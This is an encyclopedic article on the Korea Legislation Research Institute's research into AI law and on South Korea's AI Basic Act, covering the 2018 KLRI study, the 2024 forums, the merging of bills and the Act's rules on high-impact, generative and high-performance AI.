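# The Korea Legislation Research Institute and South Korea's AI Basic Act

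## The institute and its early studies of AI law, 2018 to 2023

The Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI) is a state-funded institute that studies South Korean legislation and translates it into English. It has published research on the law of artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2016. South Korea's general statute on AI is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, usually called the AI Basic Act. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Assembly merged 19 bills to produce the text, according to an entry in the OECD's AI policy database, *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which makes it harder to identify what KLRI contributed. A similarity between a KLRI study and the Act does not alone show that one led to the other, because legislators, ministries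 and other institutes were working on the same questions and had access to the same foreign legal models.

### The institute

According to KLRI's *Introduction*, a December 1989 statute created the institute, which opened in July 1990 with property contributed by the President of the Republic as founder. Since 2005 it has belonged to the National Research Council, under the Prime Minister's Office. Another member, the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), also works on AI law. In *President's Message*, KLRI's president, Han, calls it the country's only government-funded institute specialising in legislation and says it produces about 300 research reports a year. KLRI also runs a legislative policy forum and an English-language law journal. Its translations of statutes follow a published style guide, but only the Korean text has legal force.

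KLRI cannot introduce bills, because the constitution leaves that to members of the Assembly and the executive. Its work reaches them when ministries and public bodies commission studies on problems that come up in drafting, when researchers present findings at events with the Assembly's staff, and when officials cite its reports. Researchers presented the 2018 AI study at such an event, and officials cited it. KLRI now has an AI Legislation Team, which its *Organization* chart places in the Department of Future Legislation.

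### Framework acts and the European model

A framework act (*gibonbeop*) is a Korean statute that sets principles, institutions and plans for a whole field and leaves much of the detail to decrees and other laws. One example is the "intelligent information society" bill introduced by the legislator Kang Hyo-sang in February 2017. It would have created a strategy commission under the President, required a basic plan and an ethics charter, and set general rules on liability and user protection. Under Article 26, the commission could recommend that developers take out insurance and could help pay for it, in a manner to be set by presidential decree. Article 30 provided for standing assessments of the technology's impact and also left the procedures and criteria to a decree.

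The government issues this kind of decree, called an enforcement decree, within the limits of what the statute delegates, and can amend it without a vote in the Assembly. This is convenient for a technology that changes faster than a legislature works. But a company that reads only the statute may be unable to tell whether a duty applies to it, and the government may end up deciding the questions that matter most in practice, such as where a threshold lies.

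Korean drafters had a European model for the content of an AI law, the EU AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses. It prohibits a few practices and permits high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, subject to requirements including risk management, documentation and human oversight. For some lower-risk systems, such as chatbots, it mainly requires disclosure, and it leaves most other uses alone. An article in a Korean law journal, *유럽연합 인공지능법(AI Act) 최종안의 주요 내용과 입법적 시사점* (2024), identifies four risk levels and an additional category for general-purpose AI. The European Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, and the Council gave final approval on 21 May 2024. In the meantime, Korean readers could follow the proposal in some detail. For instance, *유럽연합 인공지능법안에 따른 고위험 인공지능 시스템 공급자 등의 의무* examines the duties of providers, importers, traders and users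 of high-risk systems and their effects on contract and tort law.

### The study of October 2018

KLRI took up the subject before any of this European text existed. Its researchers published a study in 2016 on international debates and possible Korean responses, and two more in 2017, one on the neutrality of algorithms and one on who counts as the author of a work made by AI. The research fellow Jang Min-sun then carried out a broader study (Jang, 2018), which involved reviewing policy in the United States, the EU, Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan, holding three workshops with legal scholars, surveying specialists, and presenting interim results on foreign legislation at a joint seminar of KLRI and the National Assembly Library.

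Jang found mainly that Korean law promoted AI but had barely begun to deal with the technology's social and economic effects. The Intelligent Robots Act of 2008 provided for basic plans, investment companies and a robot theme park, but was of little help with the legal disputes that AI might cause. The 2013 special act on information and communications technology could support AI businesses but was also of little help with such disputes. The Software Industry Promotion Act dealt mostly with ordinary software and public procurement. Only six provisions in force mentioned AI by name, one of them in a law to promote the board game Go. The Personal Information Protection Act did constrain AI, but mainly by limiting the data available to developers.

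Jang then examined three legal issues. The first was whether AI could hold rights and duties. Korean civil law grants these to human beings and, within limits, to legal persons such as companies, and treats everything else as an object. Jang concluded that AI could not have the legal standing of a human being, but could conceivably be given a limited legal personality, like a company's, if policy ever required it. Jang read the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on "electronic persons" as a way to settle who pays for damage, not as a move toward rights for machines.

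Liability received the longest treatment. Ordinary tort liability requires intent or negligence. For this purpose, an AI system has no will of its own, its owner may have done nothing, and its developer may have been unable to foresee the harm. Product liability looked more promising, but the statute defines a "product" as a movable thing, and most Korean scholars held that software alone is not one. A robot or car containing AI does qualify. Even then, the victim must show a defect and a causal link, and a system that keeps learning can cause damage even if the manufacturer built it exactly as designed. Jang found two better analogies in the liability of the owner of a defective structure and that of a person who operates a car for their own benefit, since neither depends on the liable person's own carelessness. The argument depends heavily on the premise that developers cannot foresee what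 a learning system will do. Testing makes some failures foreseeable, and the ordinary rules would arguably still work for those.

On personal data, Jang wanted the law to distinguish anonymous information from pseudonymous information. The Personal Information Protection Act could exclude anonymous information, but it would still cover pseudonymous information because someone with additional data can trace it to a person. Jang also wanted to make data easier to use while making consent more meaningful and giving people a right to refuse decisions made solely by automated means.

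The study ends with seven proposals:

1. The law should steer AI towards human benefit, which means supporting the industry while keeping human control and setting standards for use.
2. It should address the limited AI of the day, leave legal personality aside, and cover an ethics charter, user protection and responsibility for accidents.
3. Legislators should amend existing statutes in preference to passing a separate framework act, but should widen and reorganise those statutes, because they were inadequate as they stood.
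4. Strict liability, or a new model of liability, should wait for social agreement. Self-driving cars might need a special act sooner.
5. Data protection law should reconcile protection with use.
6. Ethical guidelines should do some of the work while legislation is in preparation.
7. A permanent system should assess the effects of AI technology and of the laws about it.

In the third proposal, which bears most directly on the later AI Basic Act, Jang advised against a new framework act. Jang argued that the framework bills of 2017 overlapped with existing law, that nobody could predict how the technology would develop, and that the bills tried to fix general rules of liability before society had agreed on any. Jang instead suggested expanding the Framework Act on National Informatization, the general law on the state's digital policy, into a framework act on "intelligent informatization",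 and amending the Intelligent Robots Act alongside it. Jang conceded that amending existing laws would give government policy a weaker legal footing than a new statute. Jang also approved of the standing impact assessment in Kang's bill and carried the idea over into the seventh proposal.

### What the specialists answered

The survey for the study ran online from 11 to 19 October 2018, closing only twelve days before the date on the report. With help from the newly founded Korean association for AI law, KLRI invited about 150 people who had researched AI and law or worked with AI. Fifty-three answered, including 22 at universities, 10 in courts, prosecution or other legal practice, 8 at research institutes, 4 in industry and 2 in legislatures. Forty had done research on AI, 37 of them on its legal issues. *인공지능의 법적 쟁점에 관한 전문가 의견조사* (a survey of expert opinion on the legal issues of AI),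 Jang's summary published by KLRI in spring 2019, described the survey as the first of its kind. The results are better read as the views of a small group of legal specialists than as a measure of opinion in the field.

Respondents chose the three most important of fifteen issues, then the three most urgent. The table shows the share of respondents who chose each issue.

| Issue | Important | Urgent |
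|---|---|---|
| Liability for accidents caused by malfunctioning AI | 52.8% | 54.7% |
| Legal personality and responsibility of AI | 41.5% | 32.1% |
| Protection of personal data | 39.6% | 41.5% |
| Transparency and accountability of AI decisions | 34.0% | 26.4% |
| Clearer and looser rules on the use of data | 32.1% | 52.8% |
| Shock to the labour market | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| Discrimination by algorithms | 18.9% | 22.6% |

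Counting only first choices changes the order, putting legal personality first for importance, with 32.1%, and data rules first for urgency, with 39.6%. Yet when respondents were asked directly whether the law should create a separate personality for AI, 56.6% said it was needed but premature, 22.6% said it was needed and 20.8% said it was not.

On how the law should respond overall, 35.8% of respondents preferred to keep the existing system and amend individual statutes, and 24.5% wanted to hold off and watch how self-regulation developed. Another 22.6% favoured a framework act that would promote the industry and set standards for the legal issues, and 13.2% wanted a fundamental change to the legal system. Jang read the first two groups as a majority of about 60% for staying within existing law. That is a fair reading, but the sample was small, and amendment led a framework act by seven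 people. Preferences also seem to have varied with experience. Among the 37 respondents who had studied AI's legal issues, 43.2% favoured amendment and 16.2% a framework act, whereas four of the ten legal practitioners wanted a framework act and two wanted amendment.

Respondents agreed more widely on method. Of those surveyed, 92.5% thought the law should treat AI differently according to how advanced it was, and 81.1% wanted ethical and legal measures to proceed together. On the first question, respondents were thinking of the gap between "weak" and "strong" AI, which concerns what a system can do. Their answer does not show support for the later EU approach, which mostly grades systems by what people use them for.

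### The 2020 roadmap and the first AI bills

Two years later, the survey appeared in a government plan, the joint ministries' *인공지능 법·제도·규제 정비 로드맵* (2020), a roadmap for reforming AI laws, institutions and regulations. The roadmap went to a meeting of ministers on 24 December 2020. It set out 30 tasks, each with a responsible ministry and a date. Eighteen were to promote the industry and the use of AI, and twelve were to prevent harm. In the part on legal personality, the ministries reproduced KLRI's result and headed it with the statement that personality and responsibility ranked first among the important legal issues. This use of the survey was selective, because that ranking holds only for first choices, and accident liability ranked first when all three choices were counted.

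Despite the citation, the ministries put off the question of legal personality for AI until 2023 or later, along with compensation for damage caused by AI, which KLRI's respondents had considered the most urgent matter. The earlier tasks mainly concerned data. For 2021 the ministries planned a framework act on data, a copyright exception for training AI, and a right to an explanation of automated decisions and to object to them. Companies would first check their own algorithms, and legislation would follow if necessary. Technical standards for AI in high-risk fields were due in the second half of 2022.

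A general AI law was not among the thirty. The joint ministries named the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, in force since 10 December 2020, as the basic law for the AI era. The Assembly had produced it by rewriting the Framework Act on National Informatization, as Jang had suggested in 2018, and gave it the name he had proposed. But the match is weak evidence of influence, because Jang drew on a 2017 report by Lee Won-tae of KISDI that had already recommended expanding the older act, and a legislator had proposed a smaller revision in the same direction in 2016. The ministries' reliance on sectoral amendments and ethical guidelines also matches the KLRI study, but they cited KLRI for the survey result on personality, not for this choice.

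Members of the Assembly meanwhile took the other path and introduced AI bills. The first dates from July 2020, according to the *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* entry, five months before the roadmap and nine before the European Commission's proposal. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave sponsors of later bills a new argument. The stated reasons for a bill on AI liability (no. 2120353), reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *Korea*, cite ChatGPT and the race among the EU, the United States and China to invest in AI and build a legal basis for it, so even a liability bill was justified partly by national competitiveness. By then AI bills were usually compared with the EU proposal, and *우리 ‘인공지능법 제정안’의 인공지능 규율 방향에 관한 소고* (2023) did this for the pending Korean bill. None of these bills became law. Under the constitution, bills still pending lapsed when the Assembly's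 term ended on 29 May 2024, so legislators who wanted a general AI law had to introduce it again.

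## The AI Legislation Team and the debate before the vote, 2024

KLRI set up its AI Legislation Team, headed by research fellow Lee Yoo-bong, in 2024, as legislators started again on a general AI law. Members of the Assembly introduced new bills from the start of their term on 30 May, and the EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August. When it announced a forum in November, KLRI (2024) described the team's task as improving AI legislation and devising new legislation "from a comprehensive perspective", promoting the technology while minimising its risks and side effects. KLRI did not mention any of the pending bills in this description, which is broad enough to fit almost any position on them.

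Han, KLRI's president, came closer to giving a reason at a conference in October, complaining that reviews of digital legislation had so far worked at a "micro-level" on immediate issues (KLRI, 2024). A permanent team with a general brief would be one way to address this. Lee did not lead the team for long, and by June 2025 its head was Jeong Won-jun, whom The Asia Business Daily's *Joint Academic Conference on "Legislative Policy Direction and Legal Affairs Tasks"* lists as a speaker on the Act's contents and future.

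### The forums

Lee moderated the third AI Legislation Research Forum in Sejong on 19 August 2024. It covered AI governance, meaning which public bodies should oversee AI and with what powers. Lee Jae-hoon, a law professor, explained how the European Commission and its AI Office enforce the EU AI Act. Lee Sa-bin of the Korea Institute of Public Administration described Korean policy and the new National AI Committee, which the President chairs. Ra Ki-won, an associate research fellow at KLRI, covered the United States and the United Kingdom. According to KLRI (2024), Ra argued that South Korea needed a central organisation responsible for AI safety and research institutions to study safety problems. Government officials who worked on AI services and related legislation joined the discussion. KLRI's English-language news list shows no fourth forum up to January 2025.

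Ra's call for research institutions resembles Article 12 of the Act, which allows the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), the ministry that administers the Act, to run an AI safety institute. But the idea was around before Ra spoke. The United States had founded such an institute after the 2023 AI summit in Britain, and governments meeting in Seoul in May 2024 had agreed to cooperate on AI safety science. In a review of the pending bills, the law firm Lee & Ko (2024) noted that MSIT planned to open its own institute by November and that some bills would give it a legal basis. The Act matches Ra's other proposal less closely, since it divides the work between the National AI Committee, which decides policy, and MSIT, which investigates violations.

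On 19 October Lee Yoo-bong spoke to a conference of public and private law scholars about administrative decisions that AI makes automatically. Lee set out procedural requirements for adopting, developing and operating such systems, pointed out that South Korea had no specific rules on the state's use of AI, and proposed legislation to supply them. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), who included researchers from two civil society groups, found much the same gap in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*. They point out that a general statute on administration has allowed fully automated decisions since 2021 where officials have no discretion, but that by late 2024 only one law, on imported food, had made use of it. A government guide to public-sector AI, released as a draft in 2021, was still a draft. The bills before the Assembly counted some decisions by public institutions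 as high-risk AI, but the duties they set out applied mainly to businesses.

The largest event was a forum on "AI and Future Legislation", which KLRI and the Ministry of Government Legislation held on 12 November for about 150 specialists. Juha Heikkilä, an AI adviser to the European Commission, explained the EU AI Act, and other speakers compared European, American and British approaches. Lee spoke about legislation for workplaces that people share with AI. The vice chair of the National AI Committee attended. The forum took place two weeks before the Assembly's science and ICT committee approved its combined bill, when the text could still change, but the programme dealt more with foreign models and working life than with the Korean bills.

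### The public-law study

KLRI's broadest publication on AI in 2024 was *Tasks of Public Law in Responding to Social Changes*, a 295-page study. It compares centralised regulation in Europe, separate rules for each sector in the United States, and China's combination of state support and control. It also distinguishes laws that regulate AI as a tool, laws that cover the tool and the infrastructure behind it, and laws that treat AI as an infrastructure of society. The study proposes a redesigned framework that would promote growth and national competitiveness while guarding against uses of AI that violate constitutional values. Most people in the Korean debate would have agreed with this general aim, but they disagreed about which duties were needed to guard against such uses.

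The study is more specific about cybersecurity. Korean law has separate regimes for the public sector, the private sector and critical infrastructure, which the study considers inadequate compared with those of countries such as the United States. It says AI bills had also failed to deal properly with the problem, and recommends a single legal framework with stronger regulation. Because this part criticizes bills and not an enacted law, it was probably written before the vote.

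The study proposes amending two existing statutes to address generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or similar output. Under its proposals, the Personal Information Protection Act would count operators of generative AI as "processors" of personal data, making them subject to the Act's duties. The Act would also clarify what personal data is, add exceptions, and define profiling and its legal basis. The Copyright Act would drop the phrase that ties a work to human thoughts and emotions, and would protect AI-generated works for a shorter period. The study thus applies the method Jang preferred in 2018, amending existing law, to questions that a general AI statute would largely not address.

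KLRI issued the study on 31 December 2024, five days after the Assembly passed the Act, so the publication cannot have shaped the text. Some of its arguments may have been public earlier. On 1 and 2 August, KLRI and the Korean Public Law Association held a conference on AI that, according to KLRI (2024), covered fundamental rights, data privacy, taxation, energy law and new forms of regulation, and the study covers most of these subjects. It is also unclear whether Lee's research on AI impact assessments influenced the Act's provision on them, because Lee presented the work in March 2025, as part of the institute's research results for 2024 (KLRI 2025).

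### Who drafted the bills

The drafting had begun years before at MSIT. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, writes that the ministry assigned it to the National Information Society Agency, which it oversees, and between 2020 and 2023 convened four task forces made up mainly of practising lawyers, scholars and other experts. Legislators then introduced the bills. Park explains that Korean ministries often take this route because a member's bill avoids the advance notice and regulatory impact assessment that a government bill requires.

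Like Park, Chang and colleagues conclude that MSIT in effect directed the Act's content. Their agreement makes the conclusion somewhat more credible because they dislike the Act for opposite reasons. Park, a law professor who advised MSIT against the European model in 2021, thinks the Act imitated too much of it, while Chang and colleagues think it imitated too little. Park's explanation that the ministry wanted a general law to gain authority over a field other agencies also claimed is more speculative. Park concedes that the ministry was also under pressure to legislate quickly, since the Korean public tends to blame the government for accidents that no law covers.

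An earlier version had come fairly close to passing. In February 2023 a subcommittee approved a combined bill containing the principle "allow first, regulate later". Civic groups objected that the bill promoted industry and did almost nothing to control risk. In August 2023 the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the principle and adding human rights impact assessments. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended. In 2024 the People Power Party, then in government, introduced a new bill under Jeong Jeom-sik's name, signed by all the party's legislators. It dropped the principle, but Chang and colleagues found the rest little changed.

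### The hearing of September 2024

The science and ICT committee held a public hearing on 24 September, with ten bills pending. According to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024), the governing party's bills stressed industrial development and technical support, while the opposition Democratic Party's bills put more emphasis on trustworthiness, ethics and management systems. The committee's chair, Choi Min-hee, a Democrat, urged members to merge the bills.

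The Asia Business Daily's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox for Korean AI* reports the arguments of four experts, none of them from KLRI. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor and president of the Korean Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law, asked for three exceptions to help developers:

- a controlled setting in which they could train AI on original personal data
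- permission to train on copyrighted works without prior consent, with reasonable compensation afterwards
- a licensing system for public data, under which companies would answer for any leak of personal information

Otherwise, Choi wanted the Act to state only basic principles and leave detailed rules to each sector. Bae Kyung-hoon, who directed LG's AI research institute, also wanted a minimal law that legislators could amend as the discussion developed. Bae argued that companies already had good reason to behave well because their customers' trust depended on it, and that regulation should target misuse and not the technology.

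Yoo Seung-ik, of the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, thought the bills contained too little regulation and should identify who had to comply, spell out the duties, and tell people harmed by AI where to complain. Yoo added that the launch of the National AI Committee had not given the country a supervisory system. Ko Hwan-gyeong, a lawyer at Lee & Ko, also asked for better definitions, but to keep regulation from growing too broad and to make the law compatible with foreign ones. An association representing Microsoft and other American software companies had already asked the Korean government in 2021 to clarify the terms "user", "AI business operator" and "high-risk AI", according to Park.

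### Whether to ban some uses of AI

Civic groups wanted a Korean counterpart to the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Of the eleven bills that Lee & Ko reviewed in late October, only one, by the Democrat Kwon Chil-seung, prohibited any category of AI. It banned AI that seriously infringes or threatens human dignity, peace or safety, but left the government to specify the types by enforcement decree. It would also have let the National AI Committee permit prohibited AI for purposes such as finding missing children, preventing a terrorist attack or catching criminals. Much of this was police work, which was among the uses of AI that worried civic groups most.

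The government opposed any prohibition. According to Chang and colleagues, it argued that no jurisdiction outside the EU had enacted such bans and that bans could hold back industry. The first point shows only that a Korean ban would have been unusual. The second is a stronger objection to a broadly worded ban than to a ban on a short list of practices for which few Korean companies would want to sell products. The government prevailed, and the Act prohibits no category of AI.

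Lee Hae-min, a legislator from a smaller opposition party and a former Google employee, defended this outcome after the committee's vote in The Asia Business Daily's interview *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*. Lee argued that a legislature cannot regulate what it only imagines, that a framework act should be flexible, and that later laws could deal with particular fields. This does not answer the critics' main worry, because a framework act does not oblige the Assembly to pass those later laws.

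### From "risk" to "impact"

The newspaper also credits Lee with the term "high-impact AI". Most of the bills had used "high-risk AI", as the EU does, and the committee changed the term when it merged them. Lee's argument for the change was that rules on risk tend to deal with the companies that build a service and the people who use it, and can miss others it affects. Lee gave the example of a celebrity whose voice a developer had used to train a voice model. The celebrity neither made the model nor uses it, but is clearly affected by it.

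Lee conceded that the two terms cover much the same industries and called the difference philosophical. Canada's proposed AI and Data Act had already used the new term, and Park writes that the Canadian bill strongly influenced Korean legislation. The example also fits the argument only loosely, because the celebrity's complaint is about training data. Chang and colleagues object that the Act does not require providers of general-purpose AI to disclose their training data. The committee did add a definition of "affected persons" and a principle that they should be able to obtain a meaningful explanation of AI decisions where technically and reasonably possible. But the provisions only partly carry out the aim Lee expressed in the new name. The Act gives affected persons few specific remedies, and according to Park, its duties to inform and protect are mostly owed to users.

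### The merger and the vote

By November the number of bills had risen to nineteen. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a law firm's note on the passage of the Act, attributes five to the governing party, twelve to the opposition and two to sponsors from both sides. Some provisions of the merged text can be traced to a particular bill. Jeong's, for example, required providers of generative AI to assess and reduce risks if the computation used for training exceeded a threshold set by decree, and the Act applies a similar duty to what this account calls high-performance AI.

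Chang and colleagues complain that the committee settled the text in only two subcommittee meetings after the hearing. They acknowledge several gains over the governing party's bill, including a definition of AI systems in line with the OECD's, clearer coverage of student assessment in schools, labelling of deepfakes, and power for MSIT to investigate violations. They object to weak penalties, an impact assessment that companies need only "make efforts" to carry out, and an exemption for defence and national security that, by their account, the National Intelligence Service had requested. The civic groups had written their own bill, but a legislator submitted it, as a petition, only on 3 December, after the committee had voted.

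That vote, on 26 November, was unanimous, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On the evening of 3 December President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law, and the Assembly impeached him within two weeks. The bill still reached the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December, where the chair said that members should pass it first and amend anything unfinished later. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions.

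### KLRI's connections to the drafting

No published account credits KLRI with a bill, testimony at the hearing or a clause of the committee's text. Park's survey of the parties behind the Act discusses MSIT, the committee, civic groups, the human rights commission, companies and academics, but not KLRI. The institute did have contact with officials, however. A legislative officer from the Assembly's secretariat sat on a panel at the October conference, and officials attended the August forum. Choi Kyung-jin is the closest personal link between KLRI and the hearing. Choi's association and KLRI organised a conference on generative AI in May 2023, according to the programme of KLRI and KAAIL's *Legal policy challenges and countermeasures in the era of generative AI* (2023), and Choi also spoke at the November 2024 forum. But Choi asked the committee to loosen data rules for developers, while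 KLRI's December study proposed bringing more of them under data protection law.

The partnership with the Ministry of Government Legislation is also weaker evidence of KLRI's influence on the Act than it looks. The ministry examines government bills and draft decrees, but the Act came from bills introduced by National Assembly members. Any advice KLRI gave ministry officials in November 2024 could have influenced the enforcement decree more directly than the statute.

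## The Act compared with the institute's recommendations

The Act is a new framework act for AI as a whole, the form of legislation Jang advised against in 2018. Its 43 original articles fall into six chapters, covering general principles, national institutions, support for industry, ethics and trustworthiness, supplementary rules, and penalties. KLRI (2026) publishes the English translation of the current text. The institute also had a documented influence on the law's English name, though only on the wording of a translation. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, published its translation as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Its translators chose "framework act" over the more literal "basic act" because KLRI's translation guidelines use that term.

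### Who has duties

Article 2 defines AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and understanding language. An AI system uses AI to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, with some degree of autonomy and adaptability. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF, an American technology policy institute, calls this definition too broad and urges the Assembly to limit it to systems that pose new governance problems.

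The Act places its duties on AI business operators, which may be companies, other organisations, individuals or public bodies. One type develops and supplies AI, and the other uses AI supplied by a developer to offer products or services. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), Lee Kwang-wook, a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, illustrates the second type with a shop that connects an outside language model to its customer-service chatbot. A company does not become an operator just because its staff use AI to summarise internal documents. Users, who receive AI products or services, and "affected persons" have no duties under the Act.

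Most of the Act's duties apply to operators in general, without distinguishing developers from the businesses they supply. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, criticises the Act for giving little detail on who in the supply chain must do what. MSIT has since divided the duties in legally non-binding guidelines.

Jang had listed user protection among the subjects an AI law should cover. No known KLRI proposal from before the vote covers how to divide duties along the supply chain. But the institute publishes so many reports that the lack of a known recommendation on some point is weak evidence that KLRI never made one.

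### High-impact AI

Article 2 sets a two-step test for high-impact AI. First, the system must operate in a listed field:

- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- provision and operation of healthcare
- medical devices, including digital ones
- nuclear materials and facilities
- analysis of biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan screening
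- operation of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as eligibility for services
- assessment of students from early childhood to secondary school

The government can add fields by enforcement decree. Second, the system must be likely to have a significant impact on human life, physical safety or basic rights, or to put them at risk. Software that schedules a hospital's cleaning staff would arguably pass the first step and fail the second. Under MSIT's draft guideline, the second step depended on how essential the rights at stake are and how much the AI increases the risk to them, according to the law firm BKL's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025). The draft also allowed operators to consider a system's benefits and social acceptability. Two careful companies could therefore classify similar products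 differently.

Under Article 33, operators make this judgment themselves before they supply the product or service. If unsure, they may ask MSIT for confirmation, and the ministry may consult a specialised committee. The Asia Business Daily reported that the draft decree of November 2025 gave the ministry 30 days to reply.

If the AI is high-impact, Article 31 requires the operator to tell users in advance that the product or service runs on it. Article 34 requires the operator to:

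1. run a risk management plan
2. plan how to explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, its training data, as far as technically feasible
3. run a plan to protect users
4. have people manage and oversee the system
5. keep documents that show what it has done to make the system safe and trustworthy

The National AI Committee can add measures. MSIT publishes the details of all these measures, but Article 34 only lets it "recommend" that operators follow them, so the details bind operators less than the general duties do.

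Article 35 is weaker still, because it only requires operators to "endeavor" to assess a product's effects on basic rights beforehand, including effects on vulnerable groups. Park notes that MSIT can neither issue an order nor impose a fine if an operator skips the assessment. The main incentive is that public bodies must give priority consideration to products that have been assessed. This could strongly influence a company that sells benefits software to local governments but have little effect on one that sells hiring software to private employers.

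The human oversight in Article 34 matches Jang's call to keep AI under human control. The impact assessment in Article 35 matches the 2018 study less well. Jang wanted a permanent system to assess AI technology and the laws about it, whereas the article calls for suppliers to examine their own products one at a time. Jang also wanted people to be able to refuse decisions made solely by automated means, but the Act's duties for high-impact AI include no such right. Korean law does protect people's consent and right to know about AI through Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, as Yang Seung-yeop points out in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025). Using that statute fits Jang's preference for amending existing laws.

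Lee Yoo-bong's October 2024 proposal concerned the state's own use of AI. The Act's list of fields includes decisions by public bodies, but MSIT's guidelines treat an agency that only uses a supplier's system as a user, with no duties. A separate statute on AI in public administration is closer to Lee's proposal. According to Park, it will require public bodies that use AI to carry out impact assessments from 28 February 2027. KLRI is not known to have recommended the two-step test or the list of fields.

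### A diagnostic scanner

Suppose a company trains software to find signs of a stroke on brain scans and supplies it to a device maker. The device maker builds the software into a scanner and sells it to a hospital, where a doctor uses it to examine a patient.

The developer and the device maker are both AI business operators, and the patient is an affected person. The hospital also seems to fit the definition of an operator, because it offers a medical service using AI that another business supplied. However, MSIT's guideline excludes businesses that merely provide results they obtained with AI, and so treats the hospital as a user. Park argues that this interpretation fits neither the wording of the definition nor its European model, and points out that the guideline does not bind the courts.

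Medical devices are a listed field, so the scanner meets the first step of the test. For the second step, MSIT's final guideline covers only medical devices in class 4, the highest risk class, and healthcare services in which medical professionals cannot actively intervene. A scanner in a lower class that marks images for a doctor to check would probably not be high-impact. The two companies would still have to review whether it is high-impact under Article 33, but the duties in Article 34 would not apply.

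If the scanner is in class 4, both companies have duties. Under the guideline, the developer should make the system explainable and document its training data, while the device maker should prepare and carry out the plan for explaining results. Both should manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. The maker should also attempt the impact assessment, although the hospital knows much more about its patients. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the draft decree allowed the maker to rely on measures the developer had already taken, as long as the maker did not substantially change how the system works. The final decree goes further and exempts digital medical products from some or all of the Article 34 duties if they comply with the relevant medical legislation, so in practice the companies' obligations may come mostly from medical device law.

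These measures do little for the patient. The advance notice goes to the hospital, which presumably already knows that its scanner uses AI, and the user protection plan is also for the hospital's benefit. In its guideline, MSIT tells operators to consider affected persons when the user is someone else, but Park observes that Article 34 mentions only users. The Act includes a general principle that affected persons should be able to obtain a meaningful explanation, but on MSIT's reading it does not require the hospital to give one.

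If the scanner misses a stroke, the patient has to seek compensation under other laws. Under Jang's 2018 analysis of product liability, the scanner would count as a product, but the patient would still have to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

### High-impact AI and the EU's high-risk AI

The EU's high-risk category covers many of the same uses, but with more requirements. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table*, it includes AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, as well as systems in eight areas, among them migration and the courts. Providers must also meet standards for data quality, event logging, accuracy and cybersecurity that Article 34 does not list. The EU divides duties among providers, importers, distributors and deployers (organisations that use a system), and gives people a right to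 an explanation of certain decisions. The main argument for the Korean approach is that a short list of duties costs small companies less and leaves room for the laws of each sector. The EU's own difficulties lend this some support, since it has postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring to December 2027, as Lee Kwang-wook reports. The main argument against the Korean approach is that job applicants and patients get less protection, while some duties fall on companies that cannot control how customers use their systems. This second argument seems stronger on who owes duties to whom, because a legislature can keep the list of duties short and still require operators to protect patients as well as hospitals.

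### Generative AI

The Act defines generative AI as AI that creates output by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data. Article 31 sets three rules for operators. They must tell users in advance that a product or service uses generative AI, and they must label the output as AI-generated. Operators must also disclose the origin of sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from reality, in a way that users can clearly recognise. This third rule covers what most people call deepfakes, and applies to any AI system that produces them.

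The enforcement decree makes the first rule fairly easy to meet, because the operator can put the notice in its terms of use, a contract, a manual, the packaging or an on-screen display. For labels, Park explains, MSIT distinguishes output that people view inside a service from output that they download or share. Inside the service, a logo or a line of text on the screen is enough. A downloaded file needs either a mark that people can perceive or a machine-readable mark accompanied by at least one visible or audible notice. For deepfakes, the mark itself must be one that people can perceive.

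According to Lee Kwang-wook, a business does not have to disclose its use of AI when that use is already obvious or when it uses the AI only for internal work. Art is a partial exception. The operator of a system that produces a realistic scene for a film must still disclose that AI made it, but may do so in a way that does not interfere with exhibiting or enjoying the film.

Park considers the overlap between the second and third rules a drafting error, and objects that anyone can crop out a visible mark. A more serious objection is that the Act does not regulate end users, who make most deepfakes. Someone who uses a compliant service to make a fake video, removes the label and posts the video does not breach Article 31, though other laws may apply. Labelling by operators therefore helps mostly when the person sharing the content does not mean to deceive.

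No KLRI recommendation on labelling is known from before the vote. The institute's public-law study came after the vote and dealt with personal data and copyright instead. The Act settles neither issue, which is consistent with the study because it proposed settling them in other statutes.

### High-performance AI

Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with at least the amount of computation set by decree. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and submit the results to MSIT. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. For Article 32 to apply, the decree also requires that the AI system use state-of-the-art technology and that its risks could broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. Article 32 itself mentions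 only computation, so the government narrowed the category in the decree.

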